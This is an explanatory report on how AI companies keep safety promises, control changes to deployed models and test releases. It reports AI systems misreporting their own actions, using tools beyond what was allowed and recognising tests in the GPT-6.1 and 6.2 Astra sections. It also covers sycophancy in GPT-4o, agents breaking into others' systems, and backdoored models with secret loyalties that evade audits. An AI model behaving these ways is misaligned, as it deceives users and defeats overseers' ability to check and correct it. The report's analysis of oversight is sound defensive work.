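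That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), accompanied a voluntary pause. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said no specific security or safety risk had prompted the training delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

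So Anthropic was willing to pause without a pledge requiring it to. OpenAI was too: by November 2026 it had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These were real sacrifices, and they count against the view that only binding promises change what companies do. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume when it chooses.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not increase. The clause also requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm the release, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

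These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's current position, at least on paper. OpenAI has to identify a specific event, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its competitors. However, OpenAI also decides whether its adjustment would increase overall risk. That is hard to judge even with all the facts, because it depends on how many people who could not already misuse the rival's model would misuse OpenAI's.

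The clause is also only as strong as the requirements it adjusts. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker evidence that its safeguards worked without needing to invoke the clause.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

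Earlier voluntary promises offer some evidence of what companies do after making them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 that it met it. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

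The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but this can't be right, since the other five each scored 67% or less.) Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight companies scored zero.

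These figures measure public disclosure, not how companies behaved internally. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, even though only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and there are good reasons to keep some security details secret. The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produced either. The study also can't show whether the companies acted because of their promises or would have done the same things anyway.

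The vague wording of the commitments was a large part of the problem. One asks companies to "commit generally" to measures including "empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers had to decide what would count. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, require companies to publish it, and apply only to companies for which they make sense. This advice became relevant again in September 2026, when several leading companies, including Anthropic, signed a new agreement with President Trump to police themselves.

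### Flexibility and reliance

There is a good case for letting companies change their commitments. Anthropic's original policy would have required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and survive without human help. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that this level didn't justify those safeguards, and it made the threshold a prompt for further testing instead. If that judgement was correct, a rule that nobody could amend would have diverted effort from more serious risks. A company that can never withdraw a promise will also probably promise less.

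Public goals can also be useful without binding anyone. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, although Anthropic assessed its own success.

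People outside the company make decisions based on its promises. Amodei has written that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. A customer may choose a supplier for the same reason, and a legislator may decide that regulation can wait. None of them can easily tell whether a company is amending a promise because it has learned something or because the promise has become burdensome to keep. The company may not be able to tell either, since the people who judge that a rule is mistaken are often the people who would bear the burden of following it.

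Companies could give outsiders more to rely on and still keep much of their flexibility. Anthropic's board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before it amends the policy, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent. Requiring that consent, or a month's public notice, would still let Anthropic correct a bad rule, but would make it harder to drop a good one just before it was due to apply.

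## Controlling which employees can change a deployed model

Anthropic's board must approve any amendment to the company's scaling policy, but according to xAI, a single employee was able to change what Grok told users in February 2025. Change control is meant to prevent this. Under a good system, nobody can alter a deployed model alone, and every alteration leaves a record that the person who made the change can't erase.

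Controls on which employees can change a deployed model guard against accidental as well as deliberate harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a definition of insider risk that covers anyone who uses authorised access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition covers both an engineer who restores an old instruction by mistake and one who secretly adds a new one.

Users found xAI's prompt edits quickly because they could get Grok to show its instructions or because its answers became bizarre. A change to the weights can be much harder to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) describes models that advance the interests of a particular person or organisation without users, operators or auditors being told. The beneficiary could be a hostile state or an executive at the AI company.

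In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors could detect such a loyalty. They trained small open models to encourage extreme acts that favoured one politician, but only in narrow circumstances, where the models did so about 70% of the time. The auditors could question the models but not inspect their weights. Five standard questioning techniques found nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model. Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor could pick out harmful examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms.

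These models were much smaller than those behind the main chatbots, and auditors who could inspect the weights might do better. Still, a company that can't count on finding a bad change in the finished model has a strong reason to control who can change the model.

### The steps of change control

Existing software standards cover much of this. SLSA (2025), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open standard for preventing tampering with software. Version 1.2 added a "Source Track" on how people write, review and manage source code. SLSA defines a source as an identifiable set of text and binary files, so a system prompt, a filter's settings and a file of weights could all qualify. More generally, the Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that an organisation restrict access to its stored code, including configuration, to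 the people and tools that need it.

The first step is to list every part that affects the model's answers, so that nobody can change the model through a part that was left uncontrolled by oversight. The list should include the code that assembles the prompt and the settings for computing effort, which are easy to overlook. A rule that "all prompt changes need review" doesn't define a prompt change, and this may be how the old instructions got back into Grok in July 2025. Settings also need control, as OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time showed.

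The company then puts each part under version control, a system that stores every version along with who changed it and when. This lets staff look up what was running on a given day and find the previous version. A rule telling staff to write down their edits isn't enough, because the record will be missing whenever somebody forgets or chooses not to. Weights are too large for most code repositories, but a company can store them elsewhere and record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The company can use the fingerprint to check that the weights are the ones it approved, but it also needs a record of the training data because the fingerprint can't show whether the weights are harmless.

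Restricting write access reduces the number of people who can make a change. Many employees need to read the system prompt, but few need to edit it. If 500 engineers have accounts that can edit the prompt, and a rule forbids 490 of them from doing so, somebody could still misuse or steal any of the 500 accounts. Requiring a second proof of identity at login also makes it harder to act under a colleague's name.

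Two-person approval is much stronger when software enforces it than when it is only a procedure, as xAI's prompt review seems to have been in May 2025. *REQUIREMENTS MAPPING*, a document from the SLSA project, lists the settings a code repository needs:

- Every change arrives as a formal proposal that others can inspect.
- At least one other person approves it, including someone responsible for the files it affects.
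- An approval lapses if the author alters the proposal afterwards.
- Somebody approves the most recent version of the proposal.

The last two settings prevent an author from getting approval for one text and then deploying another. The author counts as one of the two people the standard requires, so a single approval is enough.

Approval achieves little if an engineer can skip the repository and edit the live system. The software that launches the chatbot should therefore check each part and run only those that match an approved version. With only a written rule against editing the live system, engineers can still do it, and they are most tempted to when they are in a hurry.

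Companies should also log edits, approvals and changes to people's permissions. Logs don't prevent bad changes, but they stop people from hiding them, so investigators don't have to rely on the memory and honesty of the people they are investigating. Under an early draft of the SLSA standard, only trusted administrators following an established deletion policy could delete or modify the change history. Other people couldn't, even if several of them agreed to.

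Most companies need some way to skip approval in an emergency. The software can grant this access for an hour or two, alert other people when somebody uses it, and keep a case open until an independent colleague has reviewed what happened. A rule that limits the access to emergencies doesn't, on its own, require anyone to check that there was one.

### Why prompts and filters get weaker control

Companies have good reason to worry most about weights, because a thief who copies them has the whole model, while a stolen system prompt is worth little. To prevent "unsanctioned release", the White House commitments asked companies to give access to weights only to people whose jobs required it and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. When assessing weight access, Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for restricting access to code or data, because the commitment was specifically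 about weights.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that government and industry have paid too little attention to tampering. They found no framework for preventing secret or unauthorised changes equivalent to the one RAND's report on protecting weights gives companies for preventing theft. They count insiders among the likely attackers and call for strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes. They also want NIST to write voluntary guidance for protecting AI systems throughout development and use.

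Few people handle a model's weights, and a new version takes days to prepare. Many people have reasons to edit a prompt. For example, a product manager wants a friendlier tone, a lawyer wants a warning, or an engineer needs to describe a new tool. Staff who receive complaints about needless refusals want to loosen a filter the same day. Companies often treat prompt and filter edits as configuration, which tends to get a lighter review than code.

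A company can keep its weights secure while the safeguards around them fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure and a second incident on the same platforms, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtained an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights and the contractors didn't alter a model, but they had a route into the system that the company had overlooked. An inventory of access should look for such routes too.

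Companies have some reason to control prompts less strictly than model training, because a bad prompt is usually easier to notice than bad training and quicker to reverse. But a prompt edit can also reach the public within hours. A company can reasonably approve a new prompt faster than a new model, but it has less reason to let one person change the prompt alone.

### What AI companies disclose

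According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all recognise insider threats, but this does not necessarily commit the companies to stopping them. Since May 2025, for instance, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

Some promises also depend on how dangerous the models are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise of strong access controls for its training environments, code and model parameters. The promise takes effect "if and when" the company sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. Waiting for such evidence makes sense for preventing theft, since a weak model is less useful to a thief, but it makes less sense for preventing tampering, because a fairly weak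 chatbot can still mislead millions of people.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses model documentation, risk reports, blog posts and staff presentations to work out what security a typical leading AI company might have. The measures include hardware security keys, limits on which programs can run, and a requirement that access to the most sensitive assets involve several people. They are a plausible baseline for a generic company, not a finding about any real one. A real company might not count its system prompt among its most sensitive assets, so the requirement for several people might not apply to it.

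Google requires all its production workloads to use Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system that checks which programs may run and that helped inspire the SLSA security framework. Such a check could stop an engineer from launching unapproved code, but it might not cover a prompt or filter threshold that an approved program loads from somewhere else.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic writes that it was building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally" running AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code) with weaker safeguards than it intends. Controls against accidents may do little to stop an employee who deliberately weakens the safeguards.

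The companies have left out important details on other points. xAI never explained what its extra checks on prompt edits were. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing in November 2026 that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI agents took on more of its research. It had not said which decisions, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They also found it unclear which major decisions, such as deploying a model or weakening the oversight of AI agents, any leading AI company had committed to leaving to humans.

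### Which insiders the controls stop

The table gives rough judgements about five kinds of insider, on the assumption that software enforces every control except the written rule. "Exposes" means the change goes ahead but leaves evidence for someone else to find.

| Control | Careless employee | Determined employee | Administrator | Two cooperating employees | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
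| Written rule alone | Helps if they remember it | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Inventory and version control | Makes the mistake easier to find and undo | Exposes | Exposes, unless they can rewrite the history | Exposes | Exposes to staff, who may not object |
| Restricted write access | Stops most mistakes | Stops those without access | Little effect | Stops them if neither has access | Can order staff to grant access |
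| Two-person approval | Stops mistakes the reviewer notices | Stops changes the reviewer notices | Stops only if they can't switch it off alone | Little effect | Can order staff to approve |
| Deployment only from the approved record | Stops unapproved changes | Stops unapproved changes | Stops only if someone else runs the check | Little effect | Can order staff to approve |
| Logs the editor can't alter | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes only if someone else keeps the logs | Exposes both | Exposes only if someone independent reads them |
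| Review of emergency access | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes only if someone else does the review | Exposes, if neither is the reviewer | Little effect |

Careless employees are the easiest problem to deal with and probably the most common. Almost any technical control helps, because they aren't trying to get around it.

Administrators are harder to control than other employees because whoever runs the approval system can usually turn it off. The best remedy is to divide the job. One team administers the repository, a second runs the deployment check and a third keeps the logs, so an administrator who wants to make a secret change needs help from people with different managers. A small company may not have enough staff for this, but it could at least require two administrators to agree before any control is switched off.

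Two employees who collude can satisfy a two-person rule, since one can write the change and the other can approve it. The company can make this less likely by assigning reviewers instead of letting authors choose them, or by requiring a third person to approve the most serious changes. Logs still help because they record both names.

None of these controls stops a chief executive who can dismiss the people operating them. Anthropic has recommended controls that would stop such a chief executive, without committing itself to them. A company could send copies of its logs to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. That person would also need the authority to act on their contents.

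### How many improper changes get past review

Suppose a company makes 5,000 changes a year to its deployed model and 5 of them are improper. If one reviewer checks every change and catches 80% of the improper ones, an average of 1 a year gets through. An equally good, independent second reviewer catches 80% of what the first missed, so 0.2 a year get through, or about one every five years. If each reviewer catches only half, 2.5 a year get through with one reviewer and 1.25 with two.

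If one of the 5 improper changes goes through a route that nobody reviews, such as a forgotten settings page, the reviewers see only the other 4.

| Average number of improper changes that get through | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Each catches 80%; every change gets reviewed | 1 | 0.2 |
| Each catches 80%; one improper change avoids review | 1.8 | 1.16 |
| Each catches 50%; every change gets reviewed | 2.5 | 1.25 |
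| Each catches 50%; one improper change avoids review | 3 | 2 |

If reviewers catch 80% of improper changes, the company does better with one reviewer and no gap than with two reviewers and a gap, but if they catch only 50%, it does better with the second reviewer. Let *m* be the share of improper changes that a reviewer misses and *u* the share that avoid review. With one reviewer and no gap, a share *m* of improper changes gets through. With two reviewers and the gap still open, the share is *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*². Closing the gap is therefore better than adding a reviewer whenever *u* is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*), which is one sixth when reviewers catch 80% and one third when they catch half.

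Employees who make careless changes will probably use the usual route most of the time, which keeps *u* low. But a determined employee who knows of an unreviewed route will probably use it. Closing that route is therefore likely to help more than adding a second reviewer against the changes that a company should fear most.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of a second reviewer because it assumes the two reviewers judge independently. If the second reviewer trusts the first and approves half the changes without reading them, 0.6 improper changes get through at the 80% rate instead of 0.2. A company could reduce this problem by having each reviewer decide before seeing the other's decision.

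The catch rates here are invented, but a company could measure its own. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws among real changes and counting how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. US airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. They warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

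### When AI agents write the changes

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and over 90% by November. These figures cover the company's code in general, so they don't show what share of changes to Claude's own prompts and filters an AI writes. But they suggest that a rule written for human authors now applies to a small part of the work.

AI tools can increase output enough to overwhelm the people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined about 196,000 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can inspect) by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company. The company's technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times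 as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers wrote comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and continued to approve about half without comment.

This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Engineers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. These results are reassuring about ordinary mistakes, although He and colleagues point out that the measures miss some defects and incidents. They are much less reassuring about improper changes made on purpose, because a change that works as its author intended may never look like a bug.

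The study's figures can be applied to the hypothetical company. If humans review 89% of changes and catch 80% of the improper ones they see, about 1.4 of the 5 improper changes get through. If they review only 68%, about 2.3 get through. These estimates leave out whatever the AI reviewers catch, which could be a lot. They also assume that humans read as carefully as before, which seems optimistic when each has twice as much to read.

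Two-person approval also means something different when an AI writes the change. Under the SLSA settings, the author and one approver count as two parties. If an agent writes a change and one employee approves it, the software may record two parties although only one human has looked at the change. If the employee also told the agent what to write, they are approving their own idea.

The safest rule is probably to treat whoever gave the agent its task as the change's author, and to require approval from somebody else. If an agent starts a change without instructions, the company can name a responsible employee and still require a second employee to approve it. Agents should also have their own accounts, so that their edits don't appear in the log under an employee's name. Those accounts shouldn't be able to approve changes to the deployed model.

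An AI reviewer can still be a useful extra check, because it doesn't get tired and can read every line of 5,000 changes. But a second copy of the model that wrote a change is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, since both copies may well miss the same things. Anyone who can edit the AI reviewer's instructions can also influence what it approves, so it belongs in the inventory with the other parts.

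A person may also approve a change without having judged it themselves. Anthropic has acknowledged that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which people working with AI agents chose the option their agent had secret instructions to favour in 86% of cases. It is hard to say how much the agents swayed them without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway, but the figure gives some reason to worry about approvers who rely on an agent's summary of its own work. Approvers should at least read the change itself, which for a system prompt is often only a few lines.

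### The cost in speed

If a second review takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 5,000 changes a second time takes 1,250 hours a year, well over half of one employee's working time. In the 80% example, this prevents 0.8 improper changes a year. Whether that is worth the money depends on what those changes would do. A company could avoid most of this work by requiring the second reviewer only for changes to filters, access permissions and instructions on contested subjects, provided that employees can't categorize their own changes.

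Waiting for a review can matter more than the time the review takes. A change that takes 15 minutes to review may wait a day for the reviewer, and engineers who often have to wait will look for ways around the process. A control that is too slow can therefore lead to the unreviewed changes that do the most damage.

Urgent fixes are the hardest case for a two-person rule. Such a rule could have delayed OpenAI's late-night prompt edit against GPT-4o's sycophancy if nobody else was awake to approve it. Companies usually solve this by keeping two people on call, which is expensive for a small company but ordinary for one that serves hundreds of millions of users.

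Approval may also be a small part of the total delay. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The reason for the delay isn't clear, but a ten-minute check by a colleague would have added little to the total.

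A company can also let one person on call restore a recent version or switch a feature off, while still requiring a second person to approve any new text. Two people have already approved the earlier version, so restoring it gives a single employee little room to insert anything. The exception has to exclude versions that the company withdrew for safety reasons, or one employee could bring back an old fault by rolling back too far.

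## Testing, releasing and withdrawing a change

A change can make a model worse even after two people have approved it. A reviewer can read a prompt edit in full without knowing how the model will respond to it, and nobody can read a new set of weights. Companies therefore run the changed model on test requests, have their own experts try it, and release it to a small group of users before everyone else.

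### The release path

The company first runs the candidate, the version it may release, on a fixed set of requests and compares the results with the current version's. Experts then use the candidate to look for problems the tests don't cover. Next, the company does a limited release. OpenAI uses A/B tests, in which some users get the candidate while others keep the current version, and compares the two groups' ratings and habits. Anthropic sends changes to small "canary" groups first. If nothing goes wrong, the company releases the change to everyone and keeps watching for complaints and odd results. If something goes wrong, it can roll back to the earlier version.

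A limited release can also cover a single feature. Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI planned to let a group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work first.

OpenAI and Anthropic have said more about these stages than about who can stop a change at each one. The table draws mainly on their accounts of releases that went wrong.

| Stage | Who can block the change, according to those accounts |
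|---|---|
| Fixed tests | At OpenAI in April 2025, a failed safety test could block a launch, but tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress. Anthropic lists its tests without saying which can block |
| Expert trial | OpenAI's testers could only advise in April 2025. OpenAI then promised to block launches on findings like theirs |
| Limited release | Neither company names a person or team |
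| Full release | OpenAI makes a decision for each launch but does not say who makes it |
| Monitoring and rollback | Neither company says who may order a rollback |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put the sycophantic version of GPT-4o through fixed tests, an expert trial and a limited release before releasing it to everyone. The problem began during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to a request, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

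In its longer account, published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Other changes in the update concerned memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the account includes no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

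The combined model's results on the fixed tests also generally looked good, and the few users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include a test for sycophancy. The expert testers worried more about tone and style, and those who found the model slightly off did not mention sycophancy, so OpenAI released the model based on the fixed tests and the A/B test.

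The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. It measured, among other things, how often people pressed thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would naturally score well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Short-term ratings can't show whether someone who enjoys flattery now will later regret acting on it.

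OpenAI released the sycophantic model on 24 and 25 April and rolled it back on 28 and 29 April, so users had it for between three and five days. The rollback took a full day because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Fortune reported that a hacker who posts as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and to have found differences that could explain the flattery. This is weak evidence that the prompt caused it. OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday to reduce the flattery, so the two versions would probably have differed even if training were the only cause.

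### The promised reforms

OpenAI said that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it made six broader promises:

- It would block launches over problems of behaviour, including deception, even without exact measurements and even when A/B tests looked good.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
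- It would improve its fixed tests and its A/B tests.
- It would get better at testing whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

Several of these are hard to check from outside. There is no public record of how much weight experts' opinions carry in a private meeting, and a promise to "improve" a test sets no standard for the result. The promise to announce updates is more definite, and OpenAI has kept it at least in part. Its release notes recorded the cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time in early 2026, including the accidental one.

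OpenAI also logs changes to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the published report on the model's tests and risks. On 22 September 2026, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) corrected results on a health test that it had set up wrongly. It also reported updating some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. This is evidence that the tests keep changing, but not that they have become better at catching problems such as sycophancy.

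### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence on the promise to block launches is OpenAI's decision at the end of September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised and telling the user what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

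Other details rest on press reports, mostly the Wall Street Journal's. The Journal reported that OpenAI had planned an October launch, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of its own actions. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Digital Trends' summary of the Journal's reporting, says the model could also use outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credits the New York Times with a similar report that the model fell short of safety standards.

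The candidate also improved on its predecessor by being less likely to stop before a task was complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. In April 2025, despite its testers' doubts, OpenAI had released a model that users liked. This time it held back a more capable model because of how it behaved, as it had promised to do. But the promise may not have been the main reason. OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and releasing a deceptive model would have hurt the company more than usual.

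On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a passage in which OpenAI reported that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. OpenAI released the new model even though it was less honest in this respect than the version people already had.

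This may be a milder form of the problem that stopped GPT-6.1, or a different problem. Jain's quoted remarks included no score or pass mark, so outsiders can't use them to check whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. OpenAI did disclose the weakness, in line with its 2025 promise to disclose known limitations.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will treat users. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that things are getting worse. The results don't establish that, but the concern is a good reason to keep watching a model after release.

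### Faults that nobody intended

OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy because none of them measured it. In August and September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic did test for quality, but the faults were hard to detect because each affected only some requests and their symptoms differed.

The first, a routing error, misdirected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, but Anthropic found that about 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation were likely to go to the same wrong server. The share of misdirected requests was much lower on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

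On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers. The error occasionally made Claude choose very unlikely words, so an answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not say what share of requests it affected.

The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a worse bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This bug affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Again, Anthropic did not say what share of requests was affected.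 The same request could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline in output quality partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints increased on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change to how traffic was distributed. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public incident log, shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

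Anthropic's handling of Sonnet 4 is a good example of when to roll back a change. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on that model, but they reversed the change there too. Reverting had little downside, and waiting for proof could have left users with faulty answers.

Afterwards Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live system. In spring 2026 it had trouble again, with Claude Code. Two of the three changes involved, the lower default effort and the word limits in the system prompt, were deliberate. The third, released on 26 March, had a bug. It was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

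The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. One ran only on internal systems, so employees were not testing quite the same product that customers used. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public version. The continuous tests Anthropic promised in 2025 would not necessarily have caught the bug, because they were for the servers that run the model, and the bug was in how the product managed conversations.

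Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI reviewer. When given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the people who chose it already knew it contained a bug.

Users noticed both episodes before Anthropic could explain them. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code customers said the company had "gaslit" them, and that an AMD executive called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had begun investigating in early March 2026 but at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback.

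### Measuring how much a model has changed

One way to make a change visible is to measure behavioural drift, the share of test requests whose outcome differs between two versions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, write it as

D = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answer, decline or pass it to a person. If 30 out of 1,000 test requests have a different outcome under the new version, the drift is 3%.

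Drift can reveal changes that average scores hide. If two versions each refuse 5% of requests, but entirely different ones, the refusal rate is the same while the drift is 10%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so drift is mainly useful for finding requests for staff to inspect. Many chatbots also vary their answers from one attempt to the next, so it helps to run the current version twice and measure that variation. Only drift beyond that level comes from the change.

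The measure depends on how the company sorts outcomes. Abbas and colleagues point out that it can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. Flattering and frank replies both count as "answer", so the sycophantic GPT-4o could have had a drift of zero. Abbas and colleagues recommend also scoring answers for correctness, and testing each update on fresh requests as well as the fixed set.

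### How many requests a test needs

Even with the right measure, a small test can miss a real decline. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of requests that each version needs:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of bad answers from the current version and *p*₂ is the share from the candidate. *z*₁ sets how often the test finds a difference when there is none, and is 1.96 at the usual 5% significance level. *z*₂ sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and is 0.84 for 80% power. With these values, the first bracket is about 7.85.

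If bad answers rise from 2% to 3%, the second bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0291 = 0.0487. Multiplying this by 7.85 and dividing by 0.01² gives about 3,800 requests per version, and a test of that size still misses the rise one time in five.

| Rise in bad answers | Requests needed per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | About 3,800 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | About 235,000 |
| 2% to 2.1% | About 315,000 |

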